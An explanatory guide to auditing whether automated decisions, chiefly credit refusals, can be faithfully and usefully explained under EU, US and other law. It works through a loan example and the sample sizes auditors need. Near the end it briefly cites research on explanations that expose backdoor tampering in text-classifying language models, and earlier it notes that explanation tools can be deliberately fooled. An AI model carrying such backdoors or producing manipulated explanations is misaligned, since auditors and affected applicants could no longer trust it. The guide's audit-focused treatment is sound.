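# Explainability audits: how to check whether automated decisions can be explained

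## What an explainability audit checks

An explainability audit is a structured check of whether anyone can explain a given automated decision, whether the explanation matches what the system did, and whether the person who receives it can understand and use it. The stakes can be high. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, mentions medical diagnoses, loan applications and recommended jail sentences. Explainability also depends on the audience, so a system can be explainable to its engineers but not to its customers. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience" to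 comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour.

### One declined loan

Suppose a lender uses a small program to decide on loan applications. The program adds up risk points from an applicant's credit record:

| What the record shows | Risk points |
|---|---|
| High card utilisation and a short credit history, together | 4 |
| A missed payment | 3 |
| Many recent credit inquiries | 2.5 |

Card utilisation is the share of a person's card limit that they are using. A credit inquiry is a lender's check of a person's credit record, usually after they apply for credit. High utilisation and a short history add points only when they occur together. The lender declines anyone who scores above 6. One applicant has all four marks against her, so she scores 9.5 and is declined. A reference applicant, used for comparison, has none of the marks and scores 0. The point values come from *Navigating Disagreement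 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), but the cut-off of 6 is invented for this example.

An auditor who opens this file will ask whether anybody at the lender can explain how the 9.5 came about. The auditor will also ask whether the reasons in the refusal letter produced the score or merely sound likely, and whether the applicant could, from the letter alone, notice a mistake in her record or work out what to change.

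Whether she can use the letter is a harder question than it looks, because the four marks do not matter equally to the outcome:

| Change to her record | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation no longer high | 5.5 | Approved |
| History no longer short | 5.5 | Approved |
| No missed payment | 6.5 | Declined |
| Few recent inquiries | 7 | Declined |
| No missed payment and few recent inquiries | 4 | Approved |

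Suppose the letter gives two reasons, the missed payment and the inquiries. Both added points, but removing either one alone would leave her above the cut-off, while lower utilisation alone would have got her the loan. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the utilisation figure in her record were wrong, such a letter would give her no reason to check it. Such a letter is plausible because a well-known method of dividing a score among its causes splits the 4 joint points into 2 and 2, and both halves then rank below the 3 and the 2.5.

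### Models and the ways of explaining them

The lender's program is a model, a rule that turns data about a case into an output. Each input the model uses, such as card utilisation, is a feature. Its output is a number called the score, and the threshold is the value at which the decision changes. Real credit models have the same parts. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022), by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, uses a model that predicts the probability that a card applicant will default, and approves the application if that probability is at most 0.25. For one declined applicant, the researchers attributed about 60% of the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile to the age of the person's credit and about 31% to recent inquiries.

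A person could have written the lender's rule by hand. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from past cases, such as earlier loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and the result may contain so many interacting numbers that nobody can follow it. It is therefore useful to distinguish interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. A person can read and follow an interpretable model's own rules or weights without an added explanation tool. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model has made its prediction, and often that method only requires running the model on chosen inputs and observing the outputs.

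Explanations can also be local, accounting for one decision, or global, describing how the model behaves overall. The two can differ even in a model as small as the lender's. In general, high card utilisation can lower an applicant's score by 4 points, but it has no effect for someone with a long credit history, so a letter giving that person high utilisation as a reason would be wrong.

The terms "explainability" and "interpretability" have no settled definitions. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how, and they note that a 2023 NIST document reverses the two definitions. An auditor has to check how a policy or contract uses these terms before testing whether anyone complies with it.

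Four kinds of explanation are common in audits. An interpretable model is its own explanation, since anyone at the lender can calculate the 9.5 by hand from the table of points. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction, measured against a reference. For the declined applicant, the numbers might be 3 for the missed payment, 2.5 for inquiries, 2 for utilisation and 2 for short history. A decision path is the recorded sequence of data, model steps, rules and human actions that led to one decision. Hers would run from the credit record that the lender fetched, through the 9.5 and the 6-point rule, to the employee or program that sent the refusal. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have produced a different decision. For example, with lower card utilisation, she would have scored 5.5 and got the loan.

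Lenders used scorecards, simple tables of points much like the one above, long before machine learning. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) recount in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that US law has required lenders since the 1970s to give refused applicants the principal reasons, and that official guidance first published in 1985 suggested two ways of picking them. These reasons can be read directly from a scorecard but not from the more complex models that lenders have since adopted, and researchers built tools to recover them. LIME, introduced in 2016, fits a simple model around a single case, and SHAP, introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the features. A research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, further encouraged work in the field. By 2020 researchers had shown that LIME and SHAP could be deliberately fooled.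 This is one of several results that lead Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) to argue, in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, that the explanations themselves need auditing.

### A true letter and a clear letter

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did; some sources say fidelity, and Phillips and colleagues say explanation accuracy. Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader understands the explanation, measured by what the reader can then do, such as name the reason for the refusal or pick out the entry to check. An explanation can have either property without the other. Here is one letter that the lender might send:

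> Application declined. Output 9.5, limit 6.0. Active terms: UTIL_HI × HIST_SH 4.0; DELQ 3.0; INQ_HI 2.5.

And here is another:

> We are sorry that we cannot offer you a loan. Your income is too low for the amount you asked for. You are welcome to apply again once your income has risen.

The letter in code is completely faithful to the model, and its multiplication sign shows that utilisation and history affect the score only in combination, but most applicants couldn't use it. The letter about income is easy to read and tells the applicant what to do next, but the model has no income feature. If she doubled her earnings and applied again with the same credit record, she would still score 9.5.

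Automated systems sometimes give explanations that are clear but false. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated accounts on TikTok and compared the platform's stated reasons for recommending videos with what the accounts had done. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. This explanation is easy to understand, so an audit that tested only comprehension would not have caught the error.

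The two properties can also conflict, so an auditor has to do more than check each one separately. Phillips and colleagues observe that a detailed account may be accurate but of little use to some audiences, while a short one may be easy to grasp without fully describing the system. The lender could replace the first term of the coded letter with "your card balances are high", which is plain English but omits the fact that high balances counted only because her credit history was short. That omission probably matters little if she wants to know what to change, but it matters a good deal if she wants to dispute the recorded length of her history.

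An explanation can be faithful even when the decision was wrong. If the credit record overstated her card balances, a letter giving high utilisation as the reason would accurately explain a wrong decision, and would help her get it reversed. A model can also predict well while its explanations are worthless. Ralinirina and colleagues trained models on 253 records from Madagascar to classify the severity of chronic malnutrition. One model scored 0.992 on a measure of predictive performance where 1 is perfect. For some cases that it classified with near certainty, SHAP gave all 83 features an importance of zero. The dataset is small, with only three records in one of its four classes, so the figures may not carry over to other systems, but the case shows that an auditor cannot infer good explanations from good predictions.

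### Who needs explanations, and who audits them

A developer wants to find faults, such as a model that relies on an accidental pattern in its data. A case worker, such as a loan officer with the power to override the model, has to decide whether to let this refusal stand. An explanation can make that worker too trusting. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues warn in *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits* that explanation tools can create a false sense of reliability, so that errors go unnoticed. The applicant may want recourse, a change she can make that would lead to a better decision later, or she may want to contest the refusal by arguing that it was wrong and the lender should reverse it. The local explanation matters most to her, while Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect developers, validators and regulators to care more about global explanations. An auditor generally needs both, plus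 the technical detail that a customer's letter leaves out, because the job includes judging whether each of the other readers got what they needed.

Internal auditors, who work for the lender, have the easiest access to staff and records. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results. External auditors can be audit firms, academic researchers, civil society groups or, in the European Union, notified bodies, which are independent organisations that member states designate to check products against the rules. Regulators examine lenders directly, and a court may consult an expert in a lawsuit.

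Researchers disagree about whether outsiders without access to a system can audit it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses "audit" only for evaluations with formal access, which would exclude the TikTok study. The researchers in that study did catch a false reason, because they knew what their own accounts had done. But they couldn't confirm the plausible reasons from outside. An account that had commented on similar videos might have received a recommendation for some other reason, and only the platform's records or the model could show which reason was correct.

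### Auditing the explanations or auditing the model

People also use explanations to look for bias or error in a model, which is easy to confuse with auditing the explanations themselves. Damen and colleagues, for example, trained a model on a public credit dataset and applied LIME to a single loan application. According to LIME, the model gave the loan an 82% probability of turning out bad, mainly because of a low checking account and the applicant's low age. Someone auditing the model for bias would ask whether the lender may hold youth against an applicant, while someone auditing the explanation would check whether age really drove the prediction and whether a second LIME run would identify age again, since the method has a random element. The explanation has to pass these checks before it can be used as evidence of bias.

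The way an explanation is displayed also affects how well people can use it to detect bias. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), participants looked at explanations of hate-speech classifications and rated how far each prediction seemed to rest on racial bias. Two of the displays used the same attributions and differed only in whether they showed the direction of each word's effect on the prediction. Participants spotted bias better when the display left the direction out. Showing less information can therefore help people detect bias, which is another reason to keep the two kinds of audit separate.

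A model can pass an explainability audit and still fail a fairness audit, or the reverse. For example, a lender could unfairly add points to applicants' risk scores for living in a poor district, and still pass an explainability audit by saying so in every refusal letter. A model may also be biased even if its explanations show no sign of it, because post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model is fair, according to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

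### The order of work

"Is this system explainable?" is too vague a question to audit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that the honest answer will often be "yes, to a certain extent". Auditors can avoid this by breaking the question into audit criteria, which are requirements precise enough for evidence to show whether the lender meets them. One criterion might be that every reason in a refusal letter names a feature that added points to that applicant's score. Two competent auditors should agree that the coded letter meets this criterion and the income letter does not.

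*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* bases its procedure on financial auditing. The auditor scopes the system, reviews the documents the organisation submits, verifies the evidence, publishes a report and issues a certificate with the outcome. An explainability audit can follow the same steps. During scoping, the auditor draws criteria from the law and official guidance, negotiates access to the system and sets the number of decisions to check. If the lender has no way to explain its decisions, Damen and colleagues treat that as a design deficiency, which may be serious enough to make further testing pointless.

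Otherwise the auditor retraces a sample of decisions from the records to confirm that the recorded data, model version and human steps produced each outcome. The auditor then tests each type of explanation in a different way. If the lender says that its model is readable, the auditor tries to read it. The auditor checks attributions against the model's behaviour, and tests a counterfactual by entering the lower utilisation and seeing whether the model returns 5.5 and an approval. If a language model writes the reasons, the auditor scrutinises its fluent text separately.

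The auditor checks the wording later, first comparing the plain-language reasons with the model output behind them and then testing the letters on people like the applicant. Reader tests at the start would favour the income letter, because people understand it well. Finally, the auditor weighs all the results and reports, for each criterion, what the evidence supports and for which decisions.

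## What the law and official guidance require of an explanation

Laws on automated decisions use phrases such as "meaningful information" and "principal reasons", which are too vague to test a refusal letter against. Before turning them into audit criteria, an auditor has to establish who owes the explanation, which decisions require one and whether the rule is in force yet. The rules differ enough between jurisdictions that the same letter may be adequate in the United States but not in the European Union.

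### The European right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision about them. The controller, the organisation responsible for processing the data, must provide this information. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to have an individual decision explained. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case that began with a phone contract costing €10 a month.

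An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency had already told CK, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it replied that trade secrecy protected anything further. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK went to Vienna's administrative court. There it emerged that the information CK had received showed her credit standing as very good, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite.

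The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to CK, and the expert listed much the same material that an auditor would ask for. The list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation she was given.

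The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard for what the customer herself must receive. The controller has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. An algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not concise and intelligible enough. The controller must give an explanation even if the model is complex. The declined applicant's coded letter, with its "UTIL_HI × HIST_SH 4.0", would not meet this standard even though every figure in it is right. The letter about her income would also fail, because the lender never applied an income rule.

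The judges reasoned that the purpose of the right is to help people use Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which generally lets a person subject to a fully automated decision express her point of view and contest the decision. She can hardly do either without knowing the reasons. An auditor can therefore ask whether the applicant could use the letter alone to identify the entry or rule she disputes.

Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), adds that she must understand how the controller used them. The press release is not binding, but the "procedure and principles" requirement is hard to meet without some account of how the data were used, so a careful auditor will test whether the explanation covers both.

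The judges also wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the customer "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have changed the result. This remark gives one national court the option of accepting a counterfactual explanation in a case about profiling, and it is not a general endorsement of such explanations. A lender could truthfully tell the declined applicant, "With lower card utilisation, you would have got the loan," but she wouldn't learn that the model also counted her missed payment and her recent inquiries. A better letter would list all four marks and show which of them would have reversed the decision if removed alone. She would then know all the data that the model used and roughly how much each piece mattered.

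The right to check whether the data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15(1), the opening words, which give a person access to the data themselves. The auditor should therefore write separate criteria for the explanation and for access to the data. If the lender has recorded an applicant's credit utilisation wrongly, she can learn from the explanation that utilisation counted against her, but she needs a copy of her data to discover the wrong figure.

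Under a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a controller that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in each case. The Court of Justice also held that the GDPR precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. If a lender tells an auditor that its reasons are confidential, the auditor can ask whether the lender ever submitted them to an authority, although the ruling gives a private auditor no right to see them.

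### Which credit decisions are covered

The GDPR right to an explanation applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal. The Court of Justice made this harder in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. It held that a credit agency's calculation of the probability that someone will repay is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By similar reasoning, having an employee sign whatever the program recommends probably doesn't remove the applicant's right to an explanation. The auditor can check how often staff departed from the program's result, and why.

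Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) sets a broader rule for consumer loans. It applies from 20 November 2026 and covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. The consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, with the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and request a review. Because this is a directive, the auditor has to take the exact criterion from the national law that implements it. The auditor would test a refusal letter from October 2026 against the GDPR, because the new rule did not yet apply.

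### Whether Article 86 of the AI Act applies yet

The EU's AI Act has two provisions on explanation. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions for doing so. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness, and extends to decisions that a person made on the basis of the system's output.

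On the official text, Article 86 already applies, but Article 13 has been postponed. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. For Annex III systems, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, places Article 86 in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, has a general start date of 2 August 2026 and makes no exception for that chapter.

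It is far less clear what Article 86 covers at present. The article concerns "high-risk" systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could reasonably argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reasonably answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators postponed other provisions but not this one.

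The European Parliament and Council also amended Article 111, so that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly from that date. Exceptions include a 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Read literally, Article 111 could keep a private lender's existing credit model outside Article 86 for as long as the lender doesn't significantly change its design.

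Even where Article 86 does apply, it may add little, because it provides a right to an explanation only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already do so. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical impact may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. The Consumer Credit Directive further limits what it adds for consumer loans. The small program in the loan example might not count as an AI system under the Act if a person wrote its rules by hand, although the GDPR would still cover its decisions.

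For now, an auditor can reasonably test compliance with Article 86 as a secondary criterion and record the uncertainty about its scope. A finding that a lender broke EU law will be easier to defend if it is based on the GDPR or, for recent refusals, on the national law implementing Article 18(8).

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The US duty is narrower than the European one, and its official guidance is more specific. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the applicant a statement of the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can request one. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, as in "You scored 9.5 and our limit is 6."

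The official comments published with the regulation come close to being audit criteria. Under comment 9(b)(2)-2, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. Under comment 9(b)(2)-3, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. If the lender uses credit scoring, comment 9(b)(2)-4 requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the system scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

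Comment 9(b)(2)-5 does not require a particular method for selecting the reasons, but it describes two acceptable ones. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for people who scored at or just above the pass mark or for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. The reasons can differ depending on which average the lender uses to calculate attributions.

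The income letter clearly does not comply with these comments. The letter that mentions only the missed payment and the inquiries is harder to judge. Comment 9(b)(2)-5 is easiest to apply when each factor has its own score, but utilisation and short history share points, so their rank depends on whether the lender splits those points.

The lender can write an adequate notice without solving that problem. According to another comment, 9(b)(2)-1, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. Only four factors counted against this applicant, so the notice can list them all. An auditor could require a notice to include every factor whose change alone would have reversed the decision. This is an interpretation of "principal reason" that goes beyond the wording of the comments, so the auditor should label it as an interpretation.

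The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 about lenders that use complex algorithms. It said that these lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that ticking the nearest box on a sample form is not enough if the box doesn't reflect the real reason. The CFPB withdrew the circulars in 2025, along with many other guidance documents, but this did not change the regulation or its official comments, neither of which exempts complex models. The Bureau's final rule of April 2026 dealt with other parts of Regulation B and left the notice duty in place. An audit criterion should therefore cite the regulation and the comments, not the circulars.

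State law can add duties. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, would require a deployer to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how and how much the AI system contributed to it, and the type and source of the data. The deployer would also have to give the person affected a chance to correct errors and to appeal. In 2025, legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 amid attempts to rewrite it. Anyone auditing an adverse decision in Colorado has to establish which version of the law, if any, was in force on the day of the decision.

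### The UK, Canada and Australia

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published guidance with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020 that divides explanations into six types. For the declined applicant they would work as follows:

| Type | What she would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why she scored above the limit |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the program, and whom to ask for a human review |
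| Data | Which entries in her credit record the lender used, and where they came from |
| Fairness | What the lender did to avoid biased or unjustified results |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the program is |
| Impact | What the refusal may mean for her, and how the lender considered such effects |

The ICO also distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that an organisation designed and managed the system properly, from outcome-based explanations, which account for a particular result. Minutes of the meeting at which the lender approved the model are evidence about process, but they can't show why this applicant scored 9.5, so an auditor who receives a thick governance file should check that it also contains outcome evidence.

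The guidance does not fully reflect current law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions, so the ICO put the guidance under review. The six types of explanation are still a good checklist for finding gaps, but the auditor should take the legal criteria from the amended legislation and the ICO's latest guidance on automated decisions.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires government departments to give affected people a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. The directive doesn't apply to private lenders, but Quebec's private-sector privacy law does, and it entitles a person to know, on request, the reasons and the principal factors and parameters behind a fully automated decision. Australia requires less. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies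 the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially assist, and the kinds of personal information those programs use, but these general descriptions won't tell an applicant why she was refused.

### Can a technical explanation satisfy the law?

A lender that runs SHAP or a counterfactual generator on every refusal has some legal support for using these methods. The European judges accepted that it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, and Regulation B leaves the method of selecting reasons largely open.

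In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer federation BEUC argues that an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act must enable people to recognise a violation of their rights. In BEUC's view, it should tell them the system's purpose, the specific data used and how the outcome arose, and help them identify breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight or poor validation. Feature attributions and counterfactuals contain no information about oversight or validation, so if BEUC is right, even a perfectly accurate technical explanation would be incomplete.

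BEUC relies on the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, which defined the right to an explanation by its purpose. That purpose was to let people contest a decision under the GDPR, and equipping them to investigate a company's compliance with the AI Act goes well beyond that. BEUC is asking the EU for guidelines that would adopt its reading, which suggests that the point is not yet settled. Until it is, an auditor can report missing information about oversight as a weakness without calling it a breach.

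Technical explanations may also be too unreliable to count as the real reasons for a decision. Shanklin and colleagues show that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a lender could choose whichever test its explanations pass. They argue that the legal setting can justify some choices of test and rule out others. They apply this argument to a procedure that a US bank proposed for selecting the reasons in its notices, and find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but does not settle others. Auditors should therefore choose the test, and set out the legal argument for it, before seeing any results.

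The Vienna court raised a third difficulty, that a company can send a false explanation if the recipient cannot check it. No explanation method can remove this difficulty. The Court of Justice of the European Union required an account of what the company "actually applied", but it did not adopt the expert's proposal to give CK other people's scores for comparison. An applicant who receives a clear and concise letter still has to take much of it on trust, unless someone with access to the model checks it for her.

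A lawful explanation can use the output of a technical method, but running the method isn't enough to make a letter lawful. The criteria below therefore apply to the letter the applicant received, whatever tool produced it.

### From legal wording to audit criteria

Each row starts with a legal requirement and ends with something an auditor can do. The auditor should note the date of each decision, because several of these rules took effect recently or have yet to take effect.

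| Requirement | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h): explain the procedure and principles actually applied | Letter, recorded inputs, model version | Recalculate the score and check that every stated reason contributed to it |
| Same article: the person can understand which of her data the lender used | Letter, list of model features | Look for each contributing feature in the letter, then ask readers to name them |
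| GDPR Article 12(1): concise and intelligible form | Letter as sent | Give it to people like the applicant and ask what they would dispute |
| GDPR Article 15(1), opening words: access to the data | Copy of the data sent to the applicant | Compare it with the inputs in the decision record |
| Trade secrets: no blanket refusal | Correspondence with the authority or court | Confirm that the lender submitted whatever it withheld as protected |
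| Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8), from 20 November 2026 | Customer requests, replies, review records | Follow a sample of requests through to an explanation and a human review |
| AI Act Article 13, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Provider's instructions | Ask a loan officer to interpret several outputs using the instructions |
| AI Act Article 86, reach uncertain | Letter, date of first use, design changes | Settle whether the system is covered, then look for its role and the main elements of the decision |
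| Regulation B: specific principal reasons | Notice, application date | Check the deadline and reject reasons that cite only a score or internal policy |
| Comments 9(b)(2)-2 and -4: accurate reasons, no principal reason omitted | Notice, scoring rules | Match each reason to a scored factor, then change each omitted factor and rerun the model |
| Comment 9(b)(2)-5: acceptable method of selection | Selection procedure, average scores | Select the reasons again by one of the two listed methods and compare |
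| ICO guidance: process and outcome | Governance records, individual explanations | Check that the file accounts for this result as well as for the system's management |

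## Access to the system and the number of decisions to check

Most of the tests in the criteria table require the auditor to rerun the lender's model, which the lender may not allow. Consider again the letter that gives the applicant two reasons, her missed payment and her recent inquiries. What an auditor can discover about it depends on the access that the lender grants:

| Access | What the auditor could discover |
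|---|---|
| The letter and her own record | She did miss a payment and did have many inquiries |
| Letters and decisions for many applicants | Someone else with the same two marks got a loan |
| Free queries to the model | Lower card utilisation alone would have got her the loan |
| The model, its data and its code | High utilisation and a short history add 4 points together, and the lender's software split those points before choosing the reasons |

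### One letter

The applicant can check from the letter and her own record that she missed a payment, and that a missed payment is a plausible reason for refusal, but not whether it counts against everyone. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that nobody in her position can verify a single explanation from a remote system. The proof considers all the yes-or-no rules that a lender could build from the features it is willing to name. Every rule has an opposite that reverses each decision, so exactly half of the rules would refuse this applicant. Any of these would account for her refusal, and she cannot tell which of them the lender used, if any. The title refers to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for wearing white shoes. That person can test the excuse only by watching whether the bouncer lets in somebody else in white shoes.

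*Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives a similar example from lending, in which an applicant is told she has "insufficient credit history" but cannot verify this or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. An auditor who sees only letters has the same problem. They can report whether the letters arrived on time, gave specific reasons and made sense to readers, but not whether the reasons were true.

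### Many letters and decisions

Suppose a consumer group collects letters and decisions from many applicants. One of them has a missed payment and many inquiries but neither of the other marks, so he scores 5.5 and gets a loan. Comparing the two cases shows that the reasons in the first applicant's letter were not enough to cause a refusal.

A contradiction like this is strong evidence, but contradictions can be rare, so failing to find one is weak evidence. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers and looked for signs that the networks relied on four sensitive features, including age and foreign status. Replacing all four with another customer's values changed the decision in only 4.25% of tests. They calculated that a tester would need 160 pairs of profiles to be 99% confident of detecting the use of these features, and 2,555 pairs to detect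 the use of sex and personal status alone.

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how the amount of data an auditor needs grows in general. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule and a region of similar cases where it should hold. An explanation might be that the lender refuses applicants who have all four marks. The auditor receives randomly drawn cases with their decisions and explanations, and can test a rule only against other cases in its region. If the region contains a share λ of all applicants, such a case turns up about once in every 1/λ draws.

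They proved that the data requirement does grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share in the smallest region. With much less data, any auditing procedure has at least a one-in-three chance of a wrong estimate for some combination of model and explanations. They also found a procedure that succeeds with a number of cases on the order of

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ is the error rate that the auditor tolerates within a region, ε₁ is the leeway on γ, and ε₂ is the margin of error on the share of explanations that exceed it. Halving λ doubles the second term.

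Adding features can make the regions tiny. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example with d features in which, for some cases, a straight-line rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. That limit is 1 case in 27 with 4 features, 1 in 19,683 with 10, and about 1 in 1.2 billion with 20. Each extra feature roughly triples the data the auditor needs.

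This example is a worst case, and real credit data may be much easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect that explanations from Anchors, which produces rules like the one about the four marks, can still be audited for tables with few features. Their results do not cover SHAP, which doesn't specify a region. For complex systems, though, they conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

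*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, gives a reason to ask for the applicants' data as well. It calculates nearly exact sample sizes for auditing Anchors-type rules and supports the earlier finding that small regions require a lot of data. It also proves that in some settings no fixed sample size is enough, even if the auditor knows the model exactly. How often a rule holds within a region depends on which applicants occur there, and the model alone does not contain that information.

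### Free queries and full access

An auditor who can query the model freely can change each feature in the applicant's record in turn, without waiting for similar applicants. This shows which of the features left out of the lender's stated reasons would have changed the decision. But the auditor cannot tell from queries alone whether the model being queried is the one used to refuse the applicant, or how the lender chose which two of the four reasons to give.

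Full access lets the auditor read the code that selects the reasons, inspect the data and rerun everything independently. The auditor still may not be able to identify a single correct explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that no such explanation exists for a complicated model. The auditor can confirm from the source code that the explanation software follows standard practice with sensible settings, but other sensible settings may give different reasons for the same decision.

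### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may dispute it. The bank has little incentive to reveal anything that would help the customer. It chooses the explanation method, the method's settings and the reference data, and it also chooses the model from among several that predict about equally well. On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model still worked when tried on another. They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly.

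That is good advice for someone investigating discrimination, but an explainability auditor can't follow it completely, because the law requires the reasons in the applicant's letter to be accurate. The auditor can still take away much of the lender's freedom by fixing the method, settings and reference before seeing any results. The problem is also smaller for simple models like the lender's, where the only real choice is how to divide the 4 joint points.

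Defenders of post-hoc explanations reply that these explanations can save an auditor work. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) showed that if a model is a weighted sum of features, one counterfactual, the nearest profile that gets a different decision, is enough to establish whether a given feature affects the model's decisions. That profile differs from the original in every feature that has any weight, so a feature that stays the same has no weight. This works only if the auditor knows the type of model and the lender answers truthfully, an assumption that Bordt and colleagues reject.

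Other defences come from settings where people share a goal. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the image. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues for using post-hoc explanations in science. Neither defence addresses the objection about conflicts of interest, and Bordt and colleagues already accept that explanations are useful in cooperative settings. There is also some evidence from less trusting settings. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) reports that explanations helped detect tampering in language models that classify text, but calls them "useful traces, not certificates".

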